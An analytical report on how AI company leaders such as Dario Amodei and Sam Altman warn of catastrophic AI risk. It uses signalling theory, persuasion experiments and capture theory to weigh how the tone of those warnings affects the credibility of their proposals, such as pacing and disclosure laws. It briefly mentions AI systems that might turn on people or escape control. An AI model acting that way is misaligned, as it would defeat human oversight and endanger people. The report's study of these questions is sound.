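# How AI lab leaders talk about catastrophic risk, and whether their tone makes their policy proposals more or less credible

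## Who is speaking, and what credibility means here

Some of the people who run the leading artificial intelligence companies have warned for more than a decade that AI could cause a catastrophe. They still build the technology, and they ask governments to regulate it, often with measures that seem mild compared with the warnings. When a chief executive talks about extinction, some listeners believe they are hearing from an expert who sees a real danger up close. Others suspect the executive is advertising or seeking rules that would hamper competitors.

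*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shows the difficulty of judging credibility. Amodei asked readers to imagine a new country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in about 2027. He wrote that a competent security official would probably describe it to a head of state as the gravest threat in a century. He feared that AI might help a disturbed loner release a plague, and that AI systems might turn on people. Meanwhile, Anthropic was building its next generation of models, with AI writing much of the code. To address the danger of AI escaping control, Amodei first wanted a law requiring AI companies to publish their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. California and New York had already passed such laws with Anthropic's support.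 The journalist Jeremy Kahn, reviewing the essay for Fortune in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026), recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei did explain the gap. He argued in January that regulation imposes costs on companies that doubt the danger and may be right to, that clumsy rules provoke a backlash, and that nobody yet knew the dangers precisely enough to write strong rules for them. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he repeated the point about not knowing the dangers precisely and added a political reason. He wrote that disclosure laws, limits on chip exports and data on lost jobs were "not enough", but that they had felt like all that was possible while most policymakers preferred to leave the industry alone.

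These two reasons affect his credibility differently. If he asked for only a modest law because of ignorance of the dangers, that law was the policy he thought best. If his reasons were political, he asked for less than he thought the danger required, and anyone who judged his alarm by his request would have underestimated it.

### The speakers

A lab leader is a chief executive, founder or senior public spokesperson of a company that builds the most capable AI models, which the industry calls frontier models. Four matter most. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and went public in November 2026. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Elon Musk founded and leads xAI. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, in 2010 and was its chief executive until August 2026. He then became chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's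 parent company, Alphabet, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over day-to-day operations. Hassabis no longer manages the laboratory, but he still speaks with a founder's authority.

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and tracks what each company's leaders say about it, lists two xAI co-founders among the signatories but not Musk. He had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. Business Standard reported that by September 2026 all four leaders were saying AI might be advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. Their companies were raising money to go faster at the same time. Outlook India's *Why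 AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* set the warnings beside Anthropic's preparations for its share sale and a $20 billion funding round at xAI.

Employees and outside scientists also speak publicly about catastrophic risk, and the public does not always distinguish them from lab leaders. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), wrote that AI might well kill everyone. Many readers took the post for either a blunder or fear marketing by the company, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

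Other executives play the risk down. Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use to train their models, put the chance of an AI doomsday at zero. He suggested that the leaders who warn of one "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", as Hong reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). He also called such predictions irresponsible and unscientific in the interview behind that story, CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026). The Future of Life Institute has recorded similar remarks from Meta. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, dismissed talk of existential risk as "complete B.S.", and Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, compared the debate to a moral panic. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is less dismissive. He regards deception by AI systems as a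 theoretical, longer-term problem but worries about an untrustworthy government or company holding a very powerful system. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told a 2025 summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out.

All of these people have a stake in this debate. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells more chips when AI companies build faster, so a listener who discounts Amodei's claims because of his interests has the same reason to discount Huang's.

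### What the speakers are talking about

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. These outcomes differ greatly, but speakers often estimate the probability of catastrophe without specifying which one they mean. People in the field call such a personal estimate p(doom).

Axios collected several estimates of the risk from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the technology, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Amodei sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Musk has given a figure as high as 20%. These figures shouldn't be ranked by pessimism, because only Hubinger's has a deadline and Amodei's phrase covers disasters that leave most people alive. Axios set Musk's number next to Hinton's estimate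 of extinction, but the Future of Life Institute records a vaguer remark from Musk, a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad".

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Amodei instead writes of "powerful AI", which he defines more strictly. In the January essay, it must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could also run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

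Recursive self-improvement is AI building better AI with little or no human involvement. Speakers use the term for both the full process and its early stages. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's position that month was that the fully autonomous form was not happening, though AI was already speeding up parts of the research on new models. The two statements are compatible, but a listener who hears only the phrase may imagine AI building AI with no people involved.

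Amodei's remedy in the September essay was pacing: deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

### Four parts of tone

Tone is the way a speaker puts a warning. It has four parts, and a speaker can turn each up or down separately.

- Severity is how bad an outcome the words describe. Altman's "lights out for all of us", from 2023, is about as severe as a warning can be.
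- Certainty is how likely the speaker makes that outcome sound. Amodei, writing in January about AI that might turn destructive, called it "far from a certainty, but some risk".
- Urgency is how little time the speaker leaves. In the same essay Amodei wrote that he could feel "the clock ticking down".
- Imagery is the picture the words put in a listener's head, such as Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz counted 12 times in the January essay.

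Some disagreements about tone look smaller when we judge severity, urgency and certainty separately. Amodei's January essay describes severe and urgent risks, but with rather low certainty. He criticised what he called "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of talking about it, and he listed ways in which his fears might come to nothing. Readers can therefore be right to find the essay alarming for its severity and urgency, or measured for its uncertainty. The imagery isn't gloomy in itself, since Amodei had used the same definition of powerful AI in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his earlier essay about the good that AI could do.

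A speaker's degree of certainty is the hardest part of a risk estimate to convey outside a lab. Axios explained that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare it with the risk they would accept from an aeroplane or a drug, and by that standard one in ten is intolerable. A researcher may therefore choose a number to sound modest and end up frightening the public.

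### Three beliefs

Credibility also involves three separate beliefs: that the risk is real, that the speaker is sincere, and that the proposal is good. A listener can hold any of these without the others. The replies to Amodei in late 2026 show how much these beliefs can diverge. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would include safety tests, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

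Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, agreed that the danger is real but thought Amodei's proposal fell short. He answered that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). His objection hardly depends on whether Amodei is sincere.

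The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the risk at least as seriously as Amodei does, reached a more mixed verdict in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He granted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests, and sometimes does not. He welcomed several of the principles but doubted that the testing and auditing would have any force.

Huang rejects both the risk and the sincerity of the people warning about it. If the chance of doom is zero and those people know the technology well, something other than belief must explain their warnings. But a motive to exaggerate would not prove the risk is zero, because a speaker who has one may still be describing a real danger.

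Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative American site, attacked Amodei's motive and his proposal as regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the industry it governs, often its largest firms. It argued that the outside auditors Amodei wants would come from a circle of organisations and people tied to Anthropic through money, friendship or marriage. Amodei acknowledged in the September essay that critics accuse him of capture. The simplest version of the accusation, that big companies want rules that crush small ones, fits the disclosure laws badly because Anthropic pressed for exemptions for smaller developers. Those exemptions do not address Hot Air's objection, which is about who would do the auditing.

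A person who finds talk of extinction absurd may still support a disclosure law solely because they want AI companies to report cyberattacks by their own systems.

A lab leader might persuade doubters that he is sincere through what economists and biologists call a costly signal, an act that an insincere speaker would be unlikely to copy because it means giving up too much. Anthropic has offered a possible example. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company delayed its next model, by six weeks or more in Amodei's account, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI. Such a delay counts as evidence of sincerity because it gives rivals time to gain ground, but its weight is hard to judge because outsiders cannot see what Anthropic would otherwise have done. The 14 days are also well short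 of the 60 to 90 that Amodei suggested for the law. He can answer that a company loses ground to rivals if it waits alone but not if a law makes them all wait, though a company that never meant to wait for long could give the same answer.

### The ladder of requests

A request is what a speaker asks a government to do. This report ranks requests from least to most binding on companies.

| Rung | Example |
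|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported: developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents |
| Mandatory testing | Amodei, June 2026: qualified outsiders test the largest models for four kinds of danger, among them biological weapons and loss of control |
| Power to block a model | The same proposal: the government may stop the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks |
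| Limits on pace | Amodei, November 2026: a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor |
| Halt | A bill from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities |

Amodei climbed four of these rungs in eleven months but will not take the last, calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". At least one head of an AI company has gone higher. The Future of Life Institute noted that Zhang Peng of the Chinese firm Z.ai signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

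A law on a higher rung can still be weaker than one on a lower rung. Mowshowitz's complaint about weak enforcement applies at every level, and a testing requirement that no regulator enforces would bind companies less than a disclosure law with heavy fines. The ladder also doesn't rank proposals by merit. Casar thinks Amodei asks for too little, while Huang sees no doomsday to guard against, so the same request can make a speaker less credible to both.

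Four kinds of evidence bear on whether tone changes any of the three beliefs. Documents show what a leader said and asked for, and when, but not what he privately believed or how he affected listeners. Case reports trace what happened after a warning reached a hearing or a legislature, where many other causes were at work at the same time. Polls can measure how many people fear AI or distrust its makers, but seldom why. Only experiments vary the wording while keeping everything else the same, and their subjects are usually members of the public reading a short text, not legislators considering a bill.

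## What theory and older persuasion research predict

Economists call conversation cheap talk when it is non-binding and has no direct effect on what anyone gains or loses (Aumann and Hart, 2003, *Long Cheap Talk*). Much of what lab leaders say about catastrophe fits that definition. An essay about extinction doesn't oblige its author to do anything, and nobody can yet check a forecast about machines that don't exist. A careful listener can still learn something from such talk, but how much depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

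### Why listeners discount an interested speaker

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. The sender can be as vague or as false as he likes. Both know that he would prefer a somewhat different action from the one she would choose if she knew everything.

Suppose, in a textbook version of the model with invented numbers, that the danger of AI lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and a legislator thinks every value equally likely. She wants the strictness of her law to match the danger. A lab leader knows the true danger but always wants the law 0.1 stricter than she does, so if the danger is 0.5, she wants a strictness of 0.5 and he wants 0.6. If she took his figures at face value, he would add 0.1 to each of them. She foresees this and subtracts 0.1, so he adds more, and she can't learn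 the exact danger from his figures.

With these numbers, the leader can still credibly give a coarse report, saying only whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The legislator assumes the danger is in the middle of the reported range, so she sets a strictness of 0.15 if he says "below" and 0.65 if he says "above". If the danger is exactly 0.3, the leader wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he has no reason to prefer either message. At any other level of danger, he does best by sending the true one. If the strictness they want differs by 0.25 or more, even this coarse report is not credible, and she should ignore him.

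The discount applies to honest leaders too, because a legislator can't tell them apart from leaders who would shade a figure. The model also gives a reason to be wary of small differences between one executive's p(doom) and another's. If the speakers have interests of their own, a listener may be able to learn little more than that they think the danger is large.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) describes two simpler cases, and Crawford and Sobel's lies between them. Talk can reveal everything the speaker knows when speaker and listener want exactly the same thing, but nothing useful when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

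The legislator in the model knows which way the leader is biased, but people disagree about which way real lab leaders are biased. Someone who thinks companies naturally hide the dangers of their products expects a chief executive to understate the risk, and will find it hard to explain away a warning from Amodei that his product might kill people. Someone who thinks such talk advertises the product's power, or brings in rules that hurt rivals, expects exaggeration and may be unmoved by the same warning.

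In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik placed cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable statements, where a speaker may keep quiet but cannot lie, at the other. A lab leader's account of what happened in a safety test is closer to the verifiable end than a forecast of extinction is, because employees can leak the results and investors can sue over a false statement. Listeners should therefore discount the account less than the forecast.

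### Why costly acts carry more weight

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how people can prove something about themselves when their word isn't enough, using education as an example. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but employers can't tell them apart. A unit of schooling costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker only 0.5, perhaps because study comes more easily. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and a wage of 1 to everyone else. The schooling would raise either worker's wage by 1, but it would cost the less productive worker 1.5 and the more productive worker 0.75, so only the more productive worker enrols. This sorts the workers correctly even if the schooling teaches them nothing.

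A signal is credible only if it costs some types of sender less than others, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*. People often remember this as the looser claim that expensive acts are believable. But if schooling cost all workers the same, employers would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was.

A delay like Anthropic's is the obvious candidate for a signal that a lab leader's fear is sincere. Any company that holds back a model loses sales and ground to rivals, but a leader who fears the model gains time to make it safer, so he gives up less on balance than a leader who is only pretending to be afraid. The company loses almost nothing, though, if the model wasn't ready anyway.

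Endorsing someone else's call for restraint requires much less sacrifice. In a 2026 opinion piece for The New Indian Express, the policy writer Aditya Sinha observed that the heads of three rival companies endorsed Amodei's September essay within 48 hours. None of them named a rate of progress they would accept, and Sinha concluded that they gave up nothing by endorsing the essay.

### A worked example

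Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how requests and acts might combine. The numbers in this example are invented. A listener initially sees a 50% chance that a lab leader is sincere, meaning that he believes his own warning. The leader then asks for a modest law. The listener thinks there is a 60% chance that a sincere leader would do this, since some sincere leaders would ask for more, and a 90% chance that an insincere one would.

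In a hypothetical group of 100 such leaders, 50 are sincere. Thirty of the sincere leaders and 45 of the insincere ones make the modest request. Since only 30 of the 75 leaders who make the request are sincere, hearing it lowers the listener's belief that a leader is sincere from 50% to 40%.

Next the leader delays a valuable model. The listener thinks a sincere leader would do this with probability 0.3 and an insincere one with probability 0.05. Among 100 leaders who have made the modest request, 40 are sincere, and 12 of those delay. Of the 60 insincere ones, 3 delay. So 12 of the 15 leaders who delay are sincere, and the listener's estimate that this leader is sincere rises from 40% to 80%.

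The delay changes the belief so much because insincere leaders hardly ever delay. Most sincere leaders don't delay either, but that matters less because Bayes' rule uses only the ratio between the two groups' probabilities of delaying, which here is six to one.

The result depends heavily on what the listener assumes about each kind of leader:

| Assumption | Belief after the request | Belief after the delay |
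|---|---|---|
| Some sincere leaders would ask for more (0.6 against 0.9) | 40% | 80% |
| Sincere leaders also ask only for what can pass (0.9 against 0.9) | 50% | 86% |
| As in the first row, but delay is good publicity, so insincere leaders do it with probability 0.2 | 40% | 50% |

The second row assumes that both kinds of leader would make the modest request equally often. The request then carries no information about sincerity, so the first step leaves the listener at 50%. Amodei's political explanation for his early requests amounts to the same assumption, and a listener who accepts it should stop counting the mildness of those requests against him.

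An insincere leader could give the same explanation. One test is whether he asks for more when the political obstacle shrinks. A leader who was holding back should, while one who liked the modest law for its own sake should not. Amodei's requests grew during 2026. That counts in his favour, but not by much, because a bold request is also easier to make once it is popular.

A drastic request does not by itself prove that a leader is sincere. A leader risks no more by calling for a halt that no legislature will pass than by writing an essay. Even proof of sincerity would not show that the danger is real, because a sincere leader can be wrong.

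### Speakers who argue against their own interest

Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people articles on four disputed topics, including whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription. They told some readers that an article came from a trustworthy source and others that the same article came from an untrustworthy one. The trusted sources changed more minds immediately after reading, but the gap had closed a month later, apparently because readers remembered the argument and no longer connected it with its source. If warnings about AI work the same way, people who distrust Amodei today may still come to share his view of the risk.

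A speaker can overcome distrust by saying something that doesn't serve his interests. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had a convicted criminal argue about the powers of the law. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, about as persuasive as a prosecutor who took the same position.

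Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken worked out in 1978 why this happens. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their experiment, in which participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of strict and expensive changes to how the company disposed of its waste. Some participants learned about the candidate's past links with industry or with environmentalists. Others learned about his audience, which was either company workers or environmentalists and people who lived off tourism.

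Information about the candidate's past and about his audience raised different suspicions. A candidate with an environmentalist past might have a knowledge bias, meaning that he believes what he says but his background has given him a lopsided view of the facts. A candidate addressing environmentalists might have a reporting bias, meaning that he knows better but is telling the crowd what it wants to hear. Participants doubted the candidate's sincerity only when they suspected a reporting bias, but both suspicions made the speech less persuasive. A candidate who went against expectations, such as one with an industrial past, persuaded more people.

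Critics of lab leaders allege both knowledge bias and reporting bias, often without separating them. Those who think Amodei has spent too long among people who talk about doom are alleging a knowledge bias, while those who think he is performing for investors are alleging a reporting bias. Only the second charge is about his sincerity. Delaying a model in a way that hurt his company would help to answer only that charge, because someone with a distorted view of the facts might delay a model too.

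Wood's own experiment came close to testing tone. She had 288 female psychology undergraduates read an interview in which a student, "Jim H.", argued against their position on pornography on campus. He said it either "possibly" or "definitely" should (or shouldn't) be allowed. Readers thought him more objective when he was tentative, but the wording didn't affect how far they changed their minds. They also judged him less biased, but no more sincere, when his position clashed with his earlier views on free speech. Her evidence that this clash changed opinions is weak, because the effect was only marginally significant and she reports it in opposite directions in her results and discussion sections.

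Whether a speaker seems to be arguing against his own interest depends on what the listener thinks that interest is. A criminal clearly stands to lose from stronger law enforcement. It is less clear whether a chief executive loses by saying that his product might end humanity, because the warning could frighten customers away or attract investors.

### Fear and the remedy

A frightening message can also fail because fear can make listeners defensive. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three defensive reactions that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953. Some people stop paying attention, some turn on the communicator and reject the arguments, and others forget the message or play down the threat. The second reaction means that some of the distrust of lab leaders could be a way of coping with what they say rather than a considered judgment of them.

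Kim Witte's 1992 extended parallel process model is an influential account of when fear persuades. In this model, people first ask how bad a threat is and how likely it is to reach them. If the threat seems serious, they ask whether the proposed remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of stories meant to discourage heavy drinking, describes the two responses that can follow. People who believe in the remedy adopt it to control the danger, while people who don't believe in it resist the message to control their fear.

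Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues tested such ideas in a 2015 meta-analysis, which pooled results from 127 papers covering about 27,000 people. On average, frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. Messages that told people about a remedy that works did better, but messages without one did not backfire. Witte's model therefore seems to be right that a remedy helps, but too pessimistic about messages that lack one.

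Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the dispute back decades and cites critics who hold that scaring people works only in very rare cases. Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear affected attitudes more than it affected the intention to get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured behavior, and it found that a flipchart with a frightening message led to no more tetanus vaccinations than one without.

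A person can carry out all of these remedies alone, as a smoker does by quitting. An individual can do little about a superintelligent machine. The proposed remedies are laws or restraint by the companies, and the listener has to judge both whether they would work and whether anyone will adopt them. A disclosure law may look too weak to prevent extinction, while a worldwide halt might look strong enough but very unlikely to be adopted. On Witte's account, either doubt could push a frightened listener towards dismissing the danger.

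Something like this may happen with climate change. In 2011 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that dire messages made people more sceptical when they offered no solution and less sceptical when they did. The effect appeared only among people who believed strongly that the world is just. The finding became well known, but in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) said the original studies were too small to give a reliable answer and proposed replications with 6,860 people.

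### When people dislike the remedy

A workable policy may still make people less willing to believe in the problem it addresses. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, argued that people sometimes deny a danger because they object to what they would have to accept if it were real. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then read about a policy response. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 55% of Republicans accepted a rise of at least that size when the policy relied on the free market and green technology, but only 22% did when it relied on a carbon tax or other regulation. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

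This result is logically strange, because a carbon tax does not affect how sensitive the climate is. Rode and Ditto (2021), who reviewed experiments on climate belief, noted that the usual remedies involve government intervention, which conflicts with a preference for small government.

Conservatives aren't the only ones who do this. When Campbell and Kay asked about violent break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often they happen if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. Dividing the participants by party and policy leaves perhaps a few dozen people behind each percentage, so the gap between 22% and 55% is a rough estimate.

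If the effect carries over to AI, people should be more inclined to doubt the risk when the proposed remedy would hurt them. A software developer who uses Claude all day has more reason to doubt the danger when Amodei proposes slowing the next model's development than when he proposes that companies publish their test results. Lab leaders who ask for stronger measures would then make people less likely to believe in the risk, even people who have nothing against the speaker.

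### Advice and conduct

AI lab leaders warn about a technology they are building. Climate researchers who fly to conferences have a milder conflict between what they say and what they do. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) reports two large online surveys in which Americans read about a researcher who advised people to save energy and learned about the researcher's own energy use. Participants rated researchers with small footprints as much more credible and said they were more likely to follow the advice. Participants' politics also affected their attitudes, while the researcher's sex made little difference to the result.

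*No One's Perfect*, in Behavioral Scientist, reports that participants cared more about a researcher's energy use at home than about their flying, although flying adds far more to a researcher's footprint. Participants seem to have judged conduct by something other than the harm it does. A lab leader might therefore gain more credit from a small sacrifice that everybody understands than from a large but obscure one.

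In later experiments the same researchers found that an advocate's carbon footprint also affected support for public policies, and that advocates who had cut their emissions recovered most of the lost credibility. Reform is harder for a lab leader, because a climate scientist can give up flying and keep working, but the head of an AI company couldn't give up building frontier models without giving up the business. Lab leaders usually defend themselves by saying that the technology is coming anyway and that careful people had better build it. A climate scientist who heats an empty house has no equivalent defence. The climate studies can't settle whether listeners accept the one lab leaders give.

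### Capture

The economist George Stigler made the classic case for suspecting that regulation is self-serving in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry obtains its own regulation and benefits from it. A few firms each stand to gain a great deal from a favourable rule, so they lobby hard for it. The cost is spread across millions of customers, who each lose too little to fight back. Firms often prefer barriers against new competitors over subsidies, because a subsidy attracts more firms to share it.

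Sinha applied this to AI in The New Indian Express. Under a system of checkpoints, a company would need a certificate before it could release a model above a set capability level. Sinha described the sceptics' fear that this would freeze the ranking of companies on the day the law took effect. He also offered a point against the sceptics, noting that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026 and that companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. That is a fair point about Anthropic's influence at the time, but a company can be out of favour with one part of a government and still help another part write its rules.

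Bruce Yandle, another economist, added a refinement in 1983. Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from a day without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had money to support it.

The Baptists in Yandle's story could be sincere even though their law enriched bootleggers. A lab leader can be both Baptist and bootlegger, believing every word of a warning while his company profits from the rule he proposes. Evidence that a rule would help Anthropic is therefore relevant to whether the proposal is good, but much less relevant to whether Amodei means what he says, and hardly relevant to whether AI is dangerous.

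Capture also means that a request for strict regulation may not be a costly signal in Spence's sense. The speaker's own company would have to comply, but if the rule costs smaller rivals more, the company may come out ahead, and an insincere leader would gladly make the same request.

### Where the predictions collide

Spence's reasoning implies that a mild request makes a dire warning less credible, because a leader who was really afraid would be willing to give up more. Campbell and Kay's implies that a drastic request can also weaken the warning, because people who hate a proposed solution start to doubt the problem. A lab leader who asks for more to convince people who distrust mild requests will therefore lose some of the people who object to drastic ones.

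Both accounts can be right, since they mostly concern different beliefs. A mild request makes listeners doubt the speaker's sincerity, while a drastic one makes them doubt the risk. But a listener who decides the danger is imaginary may also come to suspect the speaker's motives, as Huang does. The drastic request then damages the leader's reputation for sincerity too, and the two accounts conflict.

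In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues showed 2,453 American adults an article by an invented scientist, Dr Wilson, about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In one version, he described only the dangers. In another, he also called for a law to warn the public, and in a third, for a law to impose a solution. For flu, the milder law would put up signs about hand washing, and the stronger one would make everybody get a flu shot each year. Participants then rated Dr Wilson's credibility from 1 to 8 on qualities such as expertise, honesty and sincerity.

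The results varied by topic. Asking for compulsory flu shots lowered his score by 0.38 points compared with asking for nothing. On climate change, the mild request raised it by 0.29 points and the binding one made no difference. On severe weather, both requests raised it, by 0.28 and 0.26 points, and on marijuana neither had a clear effect. These shifts are all small on such a scale. Beall and colleagues also found that much depended on the motives people saw in him, above all whether he seemed to want to serve the public.

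Earlier work with a similar invented scientist found a similar result. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reports that Dr Wilson's credibility hardly changed when he moved from facts to advocacy, and fell slightly only when he called for more nuclear power plants. In both studies, what he asked for mattered more than whether he asked for anything. The flu result fits solution aversion, if dislike of a remedy can spread to the person proposing it. Neither study properly tests signalling, because Dr Wilson gave up nothing by asking for a strict law, so he could not prove that he meant it.

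### How far the findings carry over to AI executives

Dr Wilson also had no shares in a vaccine company, and the climate researchers in the footprint surveys used fuel but didn't sell it. The criminal and the mayoral candidate are the speakers most like a lab leader in having a known stake, but even their interests were simple. The research is therefore weakest on what sets AI executives apart, a very large financial interest that might lead them either to hide the danger or to exaggerate it.

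Most participants encountered an unknown speaker once, on a subject in which they had no stake, and then filled in a questionnaire. Amodei, Altman and Musk are famous, and many people already have an opinion of them. People who have already made up their minds may react less to a change of wording than Wood's students did, and even those students changed their opinions no more in response to "definitely" than to "possibly". Experiments with messages about AI address some of these gaps, but they too rely mainly on members of the public.

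Unlike strangers reading an essay, legislators can question a lab leader in a hearing, ask their staff to check the answers, and question the leader again the following year with the earlier testimony in hand. Aumann and Hart proved that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has the information. A leader who expects to come back also has a reputation to lose, and so has more reason to be honest in a hearing than in an essay.

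## How lab leaders describe the danger

Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, when he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as the release of an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine would not need to hate people to destroy them. It might do so while pursuing some other goal, much as people who wash their hands kill bacteria without wishing them ill. He found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred.

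The post describes the danger in extremely severe terms but with little urgency. Altman was more flippant on stage that June, as Galef reported in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (2015). He said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He also said that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. The first remark looks like a forecast in writing, though Altman may have meant it mostly as a joke.

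In 2014, Elon Musk had used a more lurid image: "We are summoning the demon." Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalled the line in 2026. Musk's demon is malicious, whereas the machine Altman described was indifferent. Musk's image also blames the people who build AI, a group he later joined, because they do the summoning.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The lab leaders' best-known warning is a 22-word sentence, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. It called for the world to make "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement came out on 30 May 2023, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

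Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the statement as heads of the three leading labs, alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field. Bill Gates and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed, as did experts on other global dangers, including Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament chief, and the climate scientist Alan Robock. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the statement, pointed out that no executives from Meta had signed.

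The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. They wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to show how many experts shared that concern. The statement gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all of those could easily sign it. It is therefore good evidence that the three chief executives were willing to put their names next to the word "extinction", but readers can infer little from it about how likely they thought extinction was.

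The comparison with nuclear war was meant to be hopeful. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* explained that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war and that AI needed the same effort. Anyone who saw only the one-sentence statement probably thought of the bomb before thinking of the treaties. On the day the statement was published, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the signatories' warning was a marketing ploy.

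### Amodei's two essays

Seventeen months later Amodei, one of the signatories, published *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), a long essay about how powerful AI could help with health, mental illness, poverty, peace and work. He mostly left the risks aside because he thought people also needed an inspiring future to fight for. Fear motivates people, he wrote, but "we need hope as well". He also wanted to correct the impression that he was a "doomer" who expected AI to be mostly bad.

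Amodei said he had talked little about AI's benefits until then, and would keep talking mostly about its risks, because market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. He also thought that companies that praise AI can sound like propagandists. He disliked leaders who talked like prophets guiding their people to salvation, and he thought a science-fiction tone made audiences take the subject less seriously.

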